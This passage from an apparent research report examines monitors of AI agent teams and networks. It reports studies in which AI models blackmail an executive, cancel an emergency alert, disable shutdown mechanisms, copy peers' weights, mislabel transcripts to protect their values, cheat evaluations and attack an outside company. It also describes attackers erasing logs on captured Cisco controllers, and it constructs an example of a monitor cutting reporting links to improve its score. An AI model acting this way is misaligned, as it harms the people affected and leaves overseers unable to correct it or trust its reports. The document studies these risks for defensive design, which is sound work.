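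The model that looked for poor teamwork recommended repairs in 200 of 450 runs, and 125 of those runs ended with the right answer. It recommended none in 42 of the 117 runs that ended with a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues caution that these are not true error rates, because a team can work badly and still answer correctly, and some teams may have succeeded because of the repair. Of the 151 repairs that MANTA carried out, 92 reduced the number of warning signs and 32 increased it.

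Even so, the repairs helped overall. Without them, the average success rate on four sets of tasks fell from 71.7% to 60.8%. An unnecessary repair also does less harm than a wrongful isolation, because the team keeps all its earlier work. None of the published experiments on TacoMAS or MANTA included an attacker.

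## The Cisco controller attacks disclosed in 2026

In attacks that began in 2023, outsiders took over controllers that direct traffic between the sites of companies and government agencies. They could then rearrange those networks on purpose, whereas GitHub's and Amazon's software had rearranged their systems by mistake. The controllers ran software from Cisco, an American maker of network equipment. On 25 February 2026, Cisco disclosed the flaw that had let the attackers in.

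### How one controller directs many sites

An organisation with many offices or shops links them through a wide-area network. Traditionally, engineers configured the router at each site separately. In a software-defined wide-area network, or SD-WAN, a central controller handles most of this configuration. Each site's router reports which addresses it can reach and over which connections, such as a cable line or a mobile network. The controller passes this information to the other routers, along with the organisation's rules, such as sending phone calls over the most reliable line. The routers then send traffic directly to one another. If a shop's cable line fails, its router reports the loss, and the controller sends the other routers another route to the shop.

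In Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN, the Controller distributes routes, and administrators set the rules through a separate component, the Manager. The security company Rapid7 describes the Controller as the network's central control plane, whose messages carry all the routing information, and concludes that "compromising this service means compromising the network."

The Controller is only partly a monitor in the sense used for AI teams, because it deals with whether connections work, not whether members behave well. But it has the most dangerous powers such a monitor could hold, including rerouting traffic, adding links and changing the rules. Whoever controls it can rewrite all of $\Lambda$, the set of permitted links, which in a network of 50 sites can include up to $50 \times 49 = 2{,}450$ one-way links. An attacker could cut off one branch, or route the traffic between two others through a point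 the attacker is watching.

### What the attackers gained

According to Cisco's advisory of 25 February, the flaw was in how Controllers and Managers check other components that connect to them. Someone with no password could get past the check, log in with high privileges and change the configuration of the whole network. The flaw affected Controllers and Managers whatever their settings, and whether the customer or Cisco hosted them. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws* gives the flaw's severity score as 10, the highest possible.

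The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) reported the flaw to Cisco. ACSC's *Cisco SD-WAN Threat Hunt Guide* (2026), which agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand endorsed, explains that attackers used the flaw to add their own component to a network. The other components accepted the new one's actions as genuine. The attackers also gained full control of some of the machines.

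At least one attacker had been doing this since 2023, but investigators did not identify the flaw until late 2025, so the attacks went unnoticed for two to three years. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, attributes them to a single "highly sophisticated" attacker it calls UAT-8616.

Little public information is available about the victims. WaterISAC's *CISA Sends Emergency Directive to Mitigate Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice to water utilities, reports attacks on the networks of US federal civilian agencies. NSA's *Exploitation of Cisco SD-WAN appliances* (2026) describes targets around the world, and Cisco Talos mentions critical infrastructure. Cisco calls the exploitation "limited" but gives no number. Even an exact count of captured controllers would understate the reach of the attacks, because each one may direct hundreds of sites.

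Attackers kept returning to the same product during 2026, using both new flaws and old ones that customers had not fixed.

| Disclosed in 2026 | What the flaw gave an attacker | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Administrative access to a Controller or Manager | From 2023, by UAT-8616 |
| February (three flaws) | Access to a Manager, when an attacker combined them | From March, in ten separate clusters of attacks |
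| 14 May | The same access as the first flaw, through a different error | Limited, by UAT-8616 |
| 4 June | Full control of a Manager, for someone already logged in | From March; in a few cases, changes to the settings of site routers |
| 30 September | Administrative access to a Manager | Under way by 1 October |

The flaw disclosed in June provides the clearest evidence that attackers used a captured component to change the network itself. *Cisco Vulnerability Exploited Months Before Disclosure, Google Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Cisco as saying it had seen "limited cases" in which exploitation led to a configuration change on edge devices, the routers at the sites. Cisco did not explain what the changes did. The latest entry in the table comes from Cisco's advisory of 30 September and *Critical Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN Zero-Day Under Active Exploitation* (Palmer, 2026).

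None of these accounts describes an attacker cutting off a site or shutting down a network. ACSC's investigators also did not see the attackers move from the SD-WAN into the victims' other systems. The attackers seem to have wanted lasting, quiet access, and a branch office losing its connection would have exposed them. But they also erased records, so the lack of evidence for more drastic changes is only weak evidence that they made none.

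### What US agencies had to do

On the day of Cisco's disclosure, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Emergency Directive 26-03, which binds federal civilian agencies. MeriTalk (2026) reports that agencies had to send CISA a list of their affected systems by the end of 26 February and install Cisco's updates by 5 p.m. on 27 February. They also had to collect evidence, store their logs outside the affected systems and search for signs of intrusion, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If they found that an attacker had gained full control of a machine, they had to rebuild it.

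The directive also covered cloud companies that serve the government. FedRAMP, the government's cloud security programme, e-mailed these companies the same evening with the subject *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026) and told them, "This is NOT a test." On 11 March, CISA (2026) added further actions, including a requirement that agencies send logs to CISA's central store.

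Rebuilding was necessary because an update fixes a flaw but does not remove an attacker who is already inside. Poireault describes a case that the security company Mandiant investigated at a service provider. Between late 2025 and January 2026, unauthorised components repeatedly connected to the provider's Managers. In March, such connections appeared again on a device whose software did not have the flaw disclosed in February. Cisco told Mandiant that the attacker had not used the flaw disclosed in May either, and might instead have used credentials stolen from that device during an earlier break-in. Mandiant could not tell whether the same attacker was responsible both times.

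Updating quickly can also make it harder to find out what happened. In its May advisory, Cisco (2026) asked customers to save diagnostic records from each central component before upgrading, to preserve possible signs of an intrusion. A team that installed the update first could lose the evidence it needed to decide whether to rebuild.

### Why the controller was worth capturing

A site's router is supposed to check that an instruction comes from a genuine controller. This check stops impostors, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can act through the real controller or has joined the network as a trusted component, because the router treats that attacker's commands as valid. The router would need a separate way to judge whether an instruction made sense, such as a rule that it must never drop its last connection to headquarters. Taking over the monitor also gives an attacker more control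 than forging a source address to provoke a block, because the attacker can change the monitor's rules instead of having to work through them.

The controller also reaches every site, so an attacker who captures it can change all the branch routers with one instruction. An attacker who breaks into a single branch's router can read or disrupt that branch's traffic but must attack the other branches separately. The controller's reach is the main reason for buying an SD-WAN, so an organisation can't remove it without losing much of the benefit. Poireault reports Mandiant's view that an attacker who controls such a system can read much of a company's internal traffic for a long time without being noticed.

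Records of the controller's actions were often stored on the controller itself, where an attacker with full control could edit them. According to ACSC, the attackers deleted logs and command histories, and removed entries about their own component from the Manager's database. They also turned off the connection that some machines used to send copies of their logs elsewhere. In the service provider's case, an attacker undid its own configuration changes, deleted its files and ran a program to check that the traces were gone.

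Cisco's instructions for finding intruders had a related weakness. In its February advisory, Cisco told customers to compare the addresses in a log with the list of authorised addresses in the Manager. But the flaw affected the Manager too, and an attacker who had taken control of the Manager could perhaps have changed the list. Cisco also recommended checking each connection against the organisation's own inventory and maintenance schedule. Those records are much better evidence because the attacker would have to break into another system to alter them.

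ACSC considers system logs, together with copies sent to another machine, sufficient to detect these intrusions, but it wrote this after investigators had learned what to look for. In 2024, an administrator with perfect logs would still have had to notice one unfamiliar component among many routine connections. A simpler alarm would help against the attackers' attempt to hide. If a controller that normally sends log entries every minute stops sending them, the receiving machine can alert somebody, even if nobody knows what kind of attack is under way.

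### A worm that spread through security software

The Cisco controller's main function is routing, but products made only for protection can also let attackers in. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) describes Witty, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) that appeared on the evening of 19 March 2004. Witty could infect only computers running software from Internet Security Systems (ISS), because it exploited a programming error in several ISS products, including the BlackICE firewall and the RealSecure family of intrusion detection products.

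The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2004), where Shannon and Moore worked, reports that Witty infected about 12,000 computers, nearly all of those running ISS software. According to eWeek's *Report Says Military Computers Helped Spread Witty Worm*, it spread from one machine to more than 12,000 in just over an hour. Witty also damaged the computers it infected. Half were inactive after 12 hours, which SDSC attributes partly to this damage and partly to people blocking the worm's traffic and repairing their machines.

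The figure of 12,000 comes from CAIDA, the internet research group to which Shannon and Moore belonged. CAIDA watched a block of internet addresses that contained almost no real computers and made up about 1/256 of all addresses. Because a worm that chooses its targets at random will eventually try some of these addresses, CAIDA could count the computers that were sending it. The chance that CAIDA missed an infected computer that sent $n$ copies to random addresses is

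$$\left(\tfrac{255}{256}\right)^n,$$

or about 68% after 100 copies and 2% after 1,000.

Mikko (2004) argued in *Witty once more*, a post on the security company F-Secure's blog, that the count was probably too low. Many machines corrupted themselves almost at once, and others were behind firewalls that may have blocked the worm's outgoing copies. The formula suggests that the firewalls matter more. A fast worm can send 1,000 copies within seconds, so a computer had to fail very quickly for CAIDA to miss it, but one behind a strict firewall could run the worm for hours without CAIDA receiving anything.

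Witty could infect its victims only through the extra protection they had installed. They may still have been safer with it over the years, because the ISS products presumably stopped other attacks. But a monitor's benefit has to exceed the harm from its own flaws, and counting the attacks it stops doesn't measure that harm. Security software is especially exposed because it has to read whatever arrives, including data designed by an attacker to trigger an error.

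In September 2025, CISA ordered agencies to check Cisco firewalls for an attacker who could alter the devices' built-in startup software. A year later, Cisco Talos' *Active exploitation of Cisco Secure Firewall Management Center vulnerabilities* (2026) reported attacks through two flaws in a product that manages firewalls. Taking over that product could be worse than taking over a single firewall because it controls many of them, just as an SD-WAN controller controls many routers.

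Research on supervising untrusted AI models finds that their output can influence a monitor that reads it. The attackers in the Cisco and ISS cases exploited a different weakness, errors in conventional software, and did not have to persuade a model of anything. An AI monitor would have both weaknesses because it also runs on conventional software.

### When central control is safer

The best argument for a central controller is that an organisation can look after one component better than hundreds of scattered ones. Skilled staff can update it quickly, restrict who may connect to it and watch it closely. Agencies would have found the two-day deadline in CISA's directive much harder to meet if they had needed to update every site's router.

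The Witty worm supports this argument. Its 12,000 victims had no central controller, and it infected them the day after the flaw became public. Netcraft quotes CAIDA's conclusion that a security model in which users install their own patches "is not viable". The computers had many different owners, but they failed together because they ran the same software. Ten copies of one controller would share its flaws, much as GitHub's voting nodes shared the same rules.

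A rough calculation shows what the argument requires. Let $p$ be the yearly chance that an attacker takes over a given site's router when staff maintain each one separately. Central control lowers this chance to $p'$, because updates reach every site promptly, but adds a chance $p_c$ that an attacker captures the controller and with it all the sites. Losing every site at once is worse than losing the same number at different times, because no site can stand in for another. If it is $k$ times as bad per site, central control reduces the expected harm when

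$$p' + k\,p_c < p.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that central control cuts the yearly risk to each router from 2% to 0.5%, and that losing all the sites together is three times as bad as losing them separately. Then the controller's risk of capture, $p_c$, must be below 0.5%, a quarter of the 2% risk to a separately maintained router. A well-run controller may achieve that, but attackers try much harder to capture a controller, and between 2023 and 2025 a skilled attacker had a method that no update could stop.

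Quick updates help against flaws the manufacturer already knows about, as long as somebody installs them. Cisco released fixes for three flaws in the Manager in February 2026. After a security group published a working attack in March, Cisco Talos found ten clusters of attacks on Managers that still lacked the fixes. Some of the intruders only wanted to mine cryptocurrency. Careful maintenance is supposed to justify the risk of a central component, but these organisations had not maintained theirs carefully.

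Letting the manufacturer run the central components solves part of this problem. When Cisco fixed the flaw disclosed in May, customers of the cloud version that Cisco manages did not have to do anything. But one company then maintains the controllers of many organisations, so an attacker who took over its maintenance system might reach all of them.

Restricting connections is more useful against unknown flaws than updating quickly, because an organisation can do it without knowing what the next flaw will be. Cisco advised customers who could not update immediately to accept certain connections only from known controllers and other known addresses, and reported that this worked in a test. Its own cloud service already had such restrictions. Restrictions are harder to apply to the routers at the sites, because some telephone and internet companies keep changing their customers' addresses, as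 ACSC acknowledges.

Central control is therefore a reasonable choice when few machines can connect to the controller, staff install updates within days and the records are stored where the controller cannot reach them. Even then, the case for central maintenance is stronger than the case for unlimited central power. An organisation could update all its routers from one place and still have each router reject any instruction to disconnect its site completely. This would slow down a legitimate emergency isolation, but it would also prevent an attacker who captured the controller from cutting off every site with one command, provided the controller could not change the rule.

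## Experiments with an AI email overseer that could protect itself

An attacker had to break into Cisco's controllers to use them against their owners, but an AI model that oversees a communication channel might misuse it without any attacker if its operators' plans conflict with its goals or would shut it down. Anthropic's June 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested models in this position by having each one handle a fictional company's email and discover that an executive was about to replace it.

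### Blackmail from the company's inbox

Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes the design. Each model was told in its instructions that a company had bought it to work as an autonomous email agent. It could read the company's archive, send messages and run commands. In many versions it also had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness.

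One email showed that Kyle, an executive, planned to wipe the model at 5 p.m. and replace it with another model. A second email showed that he was having an affair. In some versions, colleagues had already tried and failed to change his mind about the wipe. Nobody suggested blackmail to the model, but in most runs it wrote to Kyle and threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the wipe.

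*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. According to Futurism, there were 100 runs per model.

Anthropic also ran the models without a threat or a conflict of goals. None of them blackmailed anyone, and the only misconduct was one leak of confidential information by Llama 4 Maverick. The models therefore resorted to blackmail because of the planned replacement, not because they were inclined to exploit every secret they came across.

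A threat to the model was enough to produce high rates of blackmail, Salib reports, even in some versions where the model had no assigned goal and read that its successor would share its priorities. Another test showed that a conflict of goals was enough to make models leak confidential plans. The company had turned away from the model's goal, and a competitor asked the model for the plans. The researchers made clear that nobody would punish or replace the model for refusing, but all 16 models still leaked the plans at least occasionally. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 4% of runs and GPT-4o in 6%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's models did so in 99% or 100%.

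Both situations are ordinary for a working monitor, since operators regularly replace models and change their instructions, but the rest of the scenario was unusual. Anthropic acknowledged that it had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer better alternatives. The emails about Kyle's colleagues, for example, made polite persuasion look hopeless. This does little to reassure Salib, because companies will keep replacing models however politely the models object. He is right about that, but blackmail also requires a damaging secret and a single person who can stop the replacement. The high rates show how these models behaved when they had no good alternative, but are little evidence of how often an overseer would be in that position.

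### An alert that had to pass through the model

In another version of the study, the model was closer to a monitor that can cut communication links. Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen. An automatic call to the emergency services had to pass through the model, which could cancel it. The company had intended the model to cancel calls during drills, according to VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives*.

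On average, the models cancelled the alert in about 60% of runs, leaving Kyle to die. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 65%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. Anthropic called the scenario "extremely contrived" and considered it even less likely than the blackmail scenario.

In the blackmail test, the email account gave the model a secret and a way to send a threat, which any employee with access to the same inbox would also have had. In the alert test, the model could protect itself because it sat between sender and receiver. Its operators had given it control of the channel for a harmless purpose, and it needed no further permission to misuse that control. The same could happen in a team of AI agents, where a monitor that can hold any message can also hold an order to replace it. This is another reason to have an off switch outside the monitor's control.

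But the study did not test whether models would change who can communicate with whom. Cancelling an alert stops one message but leaves the link in place for the next. None of the models could cut a link permanently, reroute traffic, or add and remove members, and none had the job of judging other AI agents. A model might be more or less willing to do those things than to cancel an alert. For example, a model that would refuse to let a man suffocate might still justify disconnecting a troublesome agent as routine security work.

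### Later models on the same test

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues explained why they think Claude 4 resorted to blackmail. Nearly all of its safety training consisted of conversations in which it had no tools, so it had little guidance on how to act as an agent with an email account. They think it fell back on patterns from the text it first learned from, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI, and treated the scene as the start of a dramatic story. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

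They then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged the results over three tests, for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Adding more of these examples lowered it to about 1%. Training on conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as that larger set, with one twenty-eighth of the text.

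Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the tests. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero. However, Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero on blackmail, yet Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Two models with almost the same score can therefore differ a lot in how far people should trust them with a new power, such as changing who on a team communicates with whom.

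The test is also now famous, so newer models may have been trained on text about it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their experiments by using models whose initial training predated the test's publication. In a discussion of *From 8B to Frontier*, which reran the test on other developers' models, its author remarks that the latest Claude and GPT models seem very good at telling a test from real use. Salib notes that the 2025 models blackmailed less often in runs where they suspected a test. A score of zero could therefore partly reflect a model's recognition that it is being tested.

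Results for other developers have improved too. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) ran a small version of the test on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They hoped to measure whether a prompt that makes a model consider everyone affected would improve its conduct, but the models declined to blackmail even without the prompt, so the test could not show an improvement.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found in March that self-protective scheming stemmed largely from prompts stressing how important the model's goal was. Without that language, the risk fell to almost nothing. Such prompts can't fully explain the 2025 results, since some versions of the email study assigned no goal, but they may explain more about newer models. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) placed Gemini models in 17 simulated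 jobs that gave them a reason to commit sabotage, and the models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. More realistic settings and fewer nudges generally brought the rate close to zero.

A determined search can still find much higher rates. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) adjusted their scenarios until models failed. In 11 of 20 runs of one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a research project it had objected to. This result is compatible with the Gram figure, which is a better guide to everyday risk, but it shows that some situations still bring out such behavior. An operator who gives a monitor power over every link for months should worry about both results, because the monitor will eventually encounter unusual situations.

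### Whether a model would isolate another model

Kyle's assistant was protecting itself. An overseer of AI agents also has to decide whether to cut off other models, and experiments published in spring 2026 suggest that it might avoid doing so. Computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, led by Dawn Song, used the term "peer preservation" for actions that save another model from shutdown.

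Kahn lists seven models in the experiments, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a later replication, counts eight. Each model worked for a fictional company, either evaluating another agent or managing the server that held that agent's weights, the numbers that make up a model. Doing the job honestly would lead to the other agent's shutdown.

In one of the six scenarios, the model had to grade a year of financial results that deserved a C, and a C would trigger the shutdown. In another, it could edit the file that switched the shutdown mechanism on or off. Company records showed how well the two agents had worked together, summed up as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Nobody asked the model to protect its colleague. Song told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of the task, as the prompts in some earlier experiments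 had, which was the weakness of those experiments.

All the models protected their peers to some degree. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process. Models also protected uncooperative peers, though less often. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of a peer, compared with 1% when it did not.

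The effect of trust is the most worrying part for a monitor that can isolate agents. An attacker may well compromise an agent that has worked reliably for months, which is the agent a biased monitor would be slowest to cut off. The monitor could give that agent a passing grade without tampering with anything, and the team would look healthy to its operators. An open refusal like Haiku's is much safer, because the operators then know that somebody else has to decide.

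The replication repeated parts of the experiment on five models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and level of trust. Protection again generally increased with trust, but the rates were not always close to the originals. Those for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own set-up unchanged, they also got different results from their first run, perhaps because Google had altered the model. The 99.7% figure is therefore a poor basis for predicting what the same product would do today.

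When the replicators let models reason for longer, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 protected their peers less, but Gemini 3 Flash protected them more.

The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. The four models in this comparison protected the human about as much as the AI, which weakens the idea that they were loyal to other AIs in particular. They may instead have been reluctant to harm colleagues in general. The original researchers had proposed this explanation, along with role-playing, imitation of training data and a real motive to preserve peers. Neither study identified the cause, but an overseer that is lenient toward everyone is still biased.

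Neither study tested isolation. Models may be more willing to isolate a colleague than to shut it down and delete its weights, because deletion is permanent and a monitor can restore a link in seconds. But models can act against one another when their orders conflict, as they did in Anthropic's experiment with three copies rewriting the same program, where one agent often locked the others out. A monitor might therefore be too lenient with a trusted colleague and too harsh with an agent that gets in its way.

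### Verdicts that depend on their consequences

Lynch and colleagues tested a task closer to a monitor's daily work. They gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on ethical grounds, an operator's instruction to help cause distress in AI models or to help with mass surveillance. The models, acting as judges, had to label each transcript compliant or non-compliant, and the correct label was always non-compliant.

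The researchers then changed the stated use of the labels. In the standard version, the developer would use non-compliant transcripts to train future models not to behave that way. In the reversed version, the developer would use compliant transcripts to train future models not to behave as those transcripts showed. A third version did not mention what would happen to labelled transcripts. Each judge made 90 judgements per version.

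In the standard version, five Claude models gave the wrong label in between 62% and 86% of judgements. Claude Mythos Preview had the highest rate, 85.6%, which fell to 27.8% when the prompt left out the consequence and to 16.7% when the consequence was reversed. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% in the reversed version. The transcripts were the same each time, so the models were choosing labels partly for their effects. Some acknowledged in their written reasoning that Claude had refused, then labelled the refusal compliant to protect it from being trained away.

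Models from other developers gave the wrong label in 1% to 14% of judgements in the standard version. The researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so these rates are not evidence that the other models are safer judges in general. Different transcripts might have led other models to give more wrong labels.

A more precise definition of compliance reduced the Claude judges' error rates to between 7% and 23%, but several then often declined to answer. Mythos Preview failed to return a usable label in about three quarters of its judgements. When the researchers kept the original definition and added an explicit option to decline, some judges still chose the wrong label, in up to 27% of judgements for Sonnet 4.6.

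A monitor's verdict also has consequences, since it may lead to the agent's isolation. Hiding the consequence from the judge seems to help, but a monitor that cuts the links itself necessarily knows what its verdict will do. Declining to judge is also riskier for a monitor of live agents than for a judge of old transcripts, because the system must then either leave the agent connected or cut it off, and somebody has to choose that default in advance.

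### No wish to survive is needed

Another set of experiments suggests a simpler explanation for some of this behaviour than a desire to live. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they warned each model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

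Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the models had instructions to finish the problems and nothing indicated that the shutdown mattered more. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. A stronger instruction that gave the shutdown priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2%.

A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the remaining resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. Telling the models why they were being shut down also worked, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them. A model trying to survive should have resisted more after learning that, so these models seem to have been confused about which instruction took priority.

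Pursuing a score can have similar results. In June and July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a computer-security test built an unauthorised message board and then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* describes an independent investigation by METR and Redwood, two research groups that study AI risk. Much of the activity on the board concerned ways to trick the program that scored the agents' answers, and the attack seems to have grown mainly out of attempts to learn how that program worked. The agents had also changed which of them could communicate with each other. If all 1,200 could read and write on the board, it created up to $1{,}200 \times 1{,}199$, or about 1.4 million, one-way links.

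A monitor can make a self-serving change with even less motive than that. In this constructed example, ten agents cause 20 incidents a week, two each. Each agent has a reporting link, through which 90% of its incidents reach the record that determines the monitor's score. The number of reports is

$$R = 0.9\sum_{i=1}^{10} \ell_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the number of incidents that agent $i$ causes, and $\ell_i$ is 1 if its reporting link works and 0 if the monitor has cut it. The fewer the reports, the better the monitor's score.

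| Situation | Incidents a week | Working reporting links | Reports a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| The monitor prevents half the incidents | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| The monitor cuts five reporting links | 20 | 5 | 9 |

The last two rows have the same score, so a monitor that judges its own changes by reports alone cannot tell them apart. Preventing incidents is hard, while cutting links takes a few commands, so a program that tries changes and keeps those that improve its score will probably find link-cutting first. Cutting the other five links would give it a perfect score. The program needs no concept of itself or preference about its future to do this. Cutting links is also worse than ordinary overcaution. An email filter that blocks everything at least stops the attacks, but here all 20 incidents still happen and people no longer hear about half of them.

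Dividing the reports by the number of working links exposes this cut, but can miss one that targets the agents with the most incidents. Here it gives 1.8 reports per link after the cut, compared with 0.9 after the real improvement. But if five agents cause three incidents each and the other five cause one each, cutting off the five worst leaves 4.5 reports a week, or 0.9 per link, the same as if the monitor had halved the incidents. The monitor would also have a plausible excuse, because agents that send many reports can look like sources of false alarms.

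Having people set the rules for judging agents would not solve this if they chose a measure that the monitor could improve by cutting links. A better check is for people to inspect a random sample of all ten agents' work, including agents whose links have been cut. On average, they would find twice as many incidents after the cut as after the real improvement.

### What has happened outside simulations

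There appears to be no recorded case of a deployed monitor changing a system's connections for its own benefit. GitHub's and Amazon's software made harmful changes but gained nothing from them, and the changes to Cisco networks benefited outside attackers. The OpenAI agents added links in pursuit of a score, but they were taking a test and weren't overseeing anyone.

Lynch and colleagues describe a real case in which an AI agent tried to coerce a person. The autonomous agent, known as MJ Rathbun, offered code to the maintainers of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When one maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The case resembles the blackmail of Kyle, except that this agent was pursuing its task and had no power over the maintainer's communications.

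The lack of a recorded case is only modestly reassuring, because few organisations have yet given an AI monitor control over links, and so few monitors have had the chance to misuse it. Operators might also fail to recognise a self-serving cut. In the example with ten agents, the log would show that the monitor disconnected five noisy reporting links and that reported incidents then fell by half, which many operators would take for success.

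## Designs that divide the power to propose, approve, carry out and audit

The monitor in the last example could raise its score by cutting five reporting links because it chose the cuts, made them and wrote the log entries explaining them. Several recent designs for AI agents give these jobs to different components. Companies divided such jobs long before AI, for example by not letting the clerk who requests a payment approve it.

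### Two keys and a protected log

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed principles for building secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of them, separation of privilege, is that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one. Their examples were a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the command. If different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, trick or betrayal can open the lock.

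Requiring two keys also has a drawback, because losing either one locks everybody out. If a monitor needs a second approval before it can isolate an agent, it is less likely to isolate one wrongly, but also less likely to isolate one when the team needs it to.

Control AC-5, on separation of duties, in NIST's catalogue of security controls (Special Publication 800-53) requires organisations to identify the duties that different people should hold and to set access rights to match. NIST adds that the people who manage access control should not also manage the audit. Control AU-9 requires organisations to protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion. The attackers who took over Cisco's controllers could erase their traces because many of the logs were on the machines they controlled.

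According to NIST, AC-5 reduces the risk of abuse "without collusion". If two roles work together, or one attacker controls both, separating them does not prevent abuse. This is a particular problem with AI agents because, as the risk-management company Kovrr has pointed out, agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by passing them through one another.

### AgentCity, where agents write rules for their own work

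*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, April 2026) proposes a way to govern agents that belong to many owners. The design is meant to prevent what Ruan had called a "Logic Monopoly" in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), in which the same agents plan the work, do it and judge the result. It divides these powers using smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can rewrite.

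The agents legislate by dividing a goal into tasks and voting on each task's budget, deadline and quality standard. A proposal needs five sponsors and a turnout of 60%, and each voter ranks all the options. Software then executes the decision. Agents bid for the tasks, and the contracts take each task through the same seven stages. Humans adjudicate disputes. Every agent has a registered human owner, who can lose a deposit if the agent misbehaves.

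Humans also set the rules for judging the agents, including how reputation rises and falls and how suspicious behaviour must be before work stops. The agents can't vote to change these rules. This restriction would keep a monitor from rewriting its own scoring formula, but not from cutting the links that supply the formula with data.

A program called the Guardian can stop an agent's work automatically. Before the Guardian examines a task, the agent must submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its activity log, so that it can't alter the log later. The Guardian then uses two separate scoring programs to measure how far the agent's behaviour has moved from its usual pattern. If the difference is too large, the Guardian freezes the work and refers the case to the Override Panel, a group of at least five people who decide whether to lift the freeze and can punish the owner.

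The Guardian detects changes in an agent's behaviour, which are not always misbehaviour. It may find an honest agent suspicious for doing a new kind of task for the first time, and it may miss an agent that was hostile from the start, because hostile behaviour is that agent's baseline. BlindGuard had a similar weakness with honest agents that answered in an unusual way. Ruan and Zhang give no false-positive rate for the Guardian.

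They try to make bribing the panel unprofitable by having its $q$ members put up deposits that together equal the value of the mission, $V_m$. They assume that a briber must win over two thirds of the members and make up for each one's lost deposit:

$$C_{\text{bribe}} \ge \lceil 2q/3 \rceil \times \frac{V_m}{q}$$

With five members, the cost is 80% of the mission's value, and with seven it is 71%. That should discourage a thief who can steal only part of the money. It does less to discourage a saboteur, such as a competitor who would gain more from having an agent frozen than the mission is worth.

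Nearly all of AgentCity's claims are still untested. Ruan and Zhang published 23 hypotheses for their main experiment in advance, including that the full system would complete more than 80% of its milestones, but the April paper reports that the experiments are still in progress. Only pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts are finished. These showed that the simulation ran properly and that different forms of government produced measurably different results.

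The planned experiment runs 200 agents for 200 rounds. Halfway through, 15 hostile agents join and 20 of the most reputable agents leave. Five of the newcomers vote as a bloc, but they submit identical rankings, which Ruan and Zhang acknowledge is the easiest kind of collusion to detect. A program with fixed rules stands in for the human adjudicators. Four "clerk" agents register members, run debates, supply evidence and turn decisions into contracts, and the experiment assumes they are trustworthy. It therefore doesn't test what happens if a clerk is captured, which could do much the same damage as a captured monitor. Ruan and Zhang also say that the design has no defence left if the panel is compromised and most of the agents are hostile.

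### Four roles and an approval that works once

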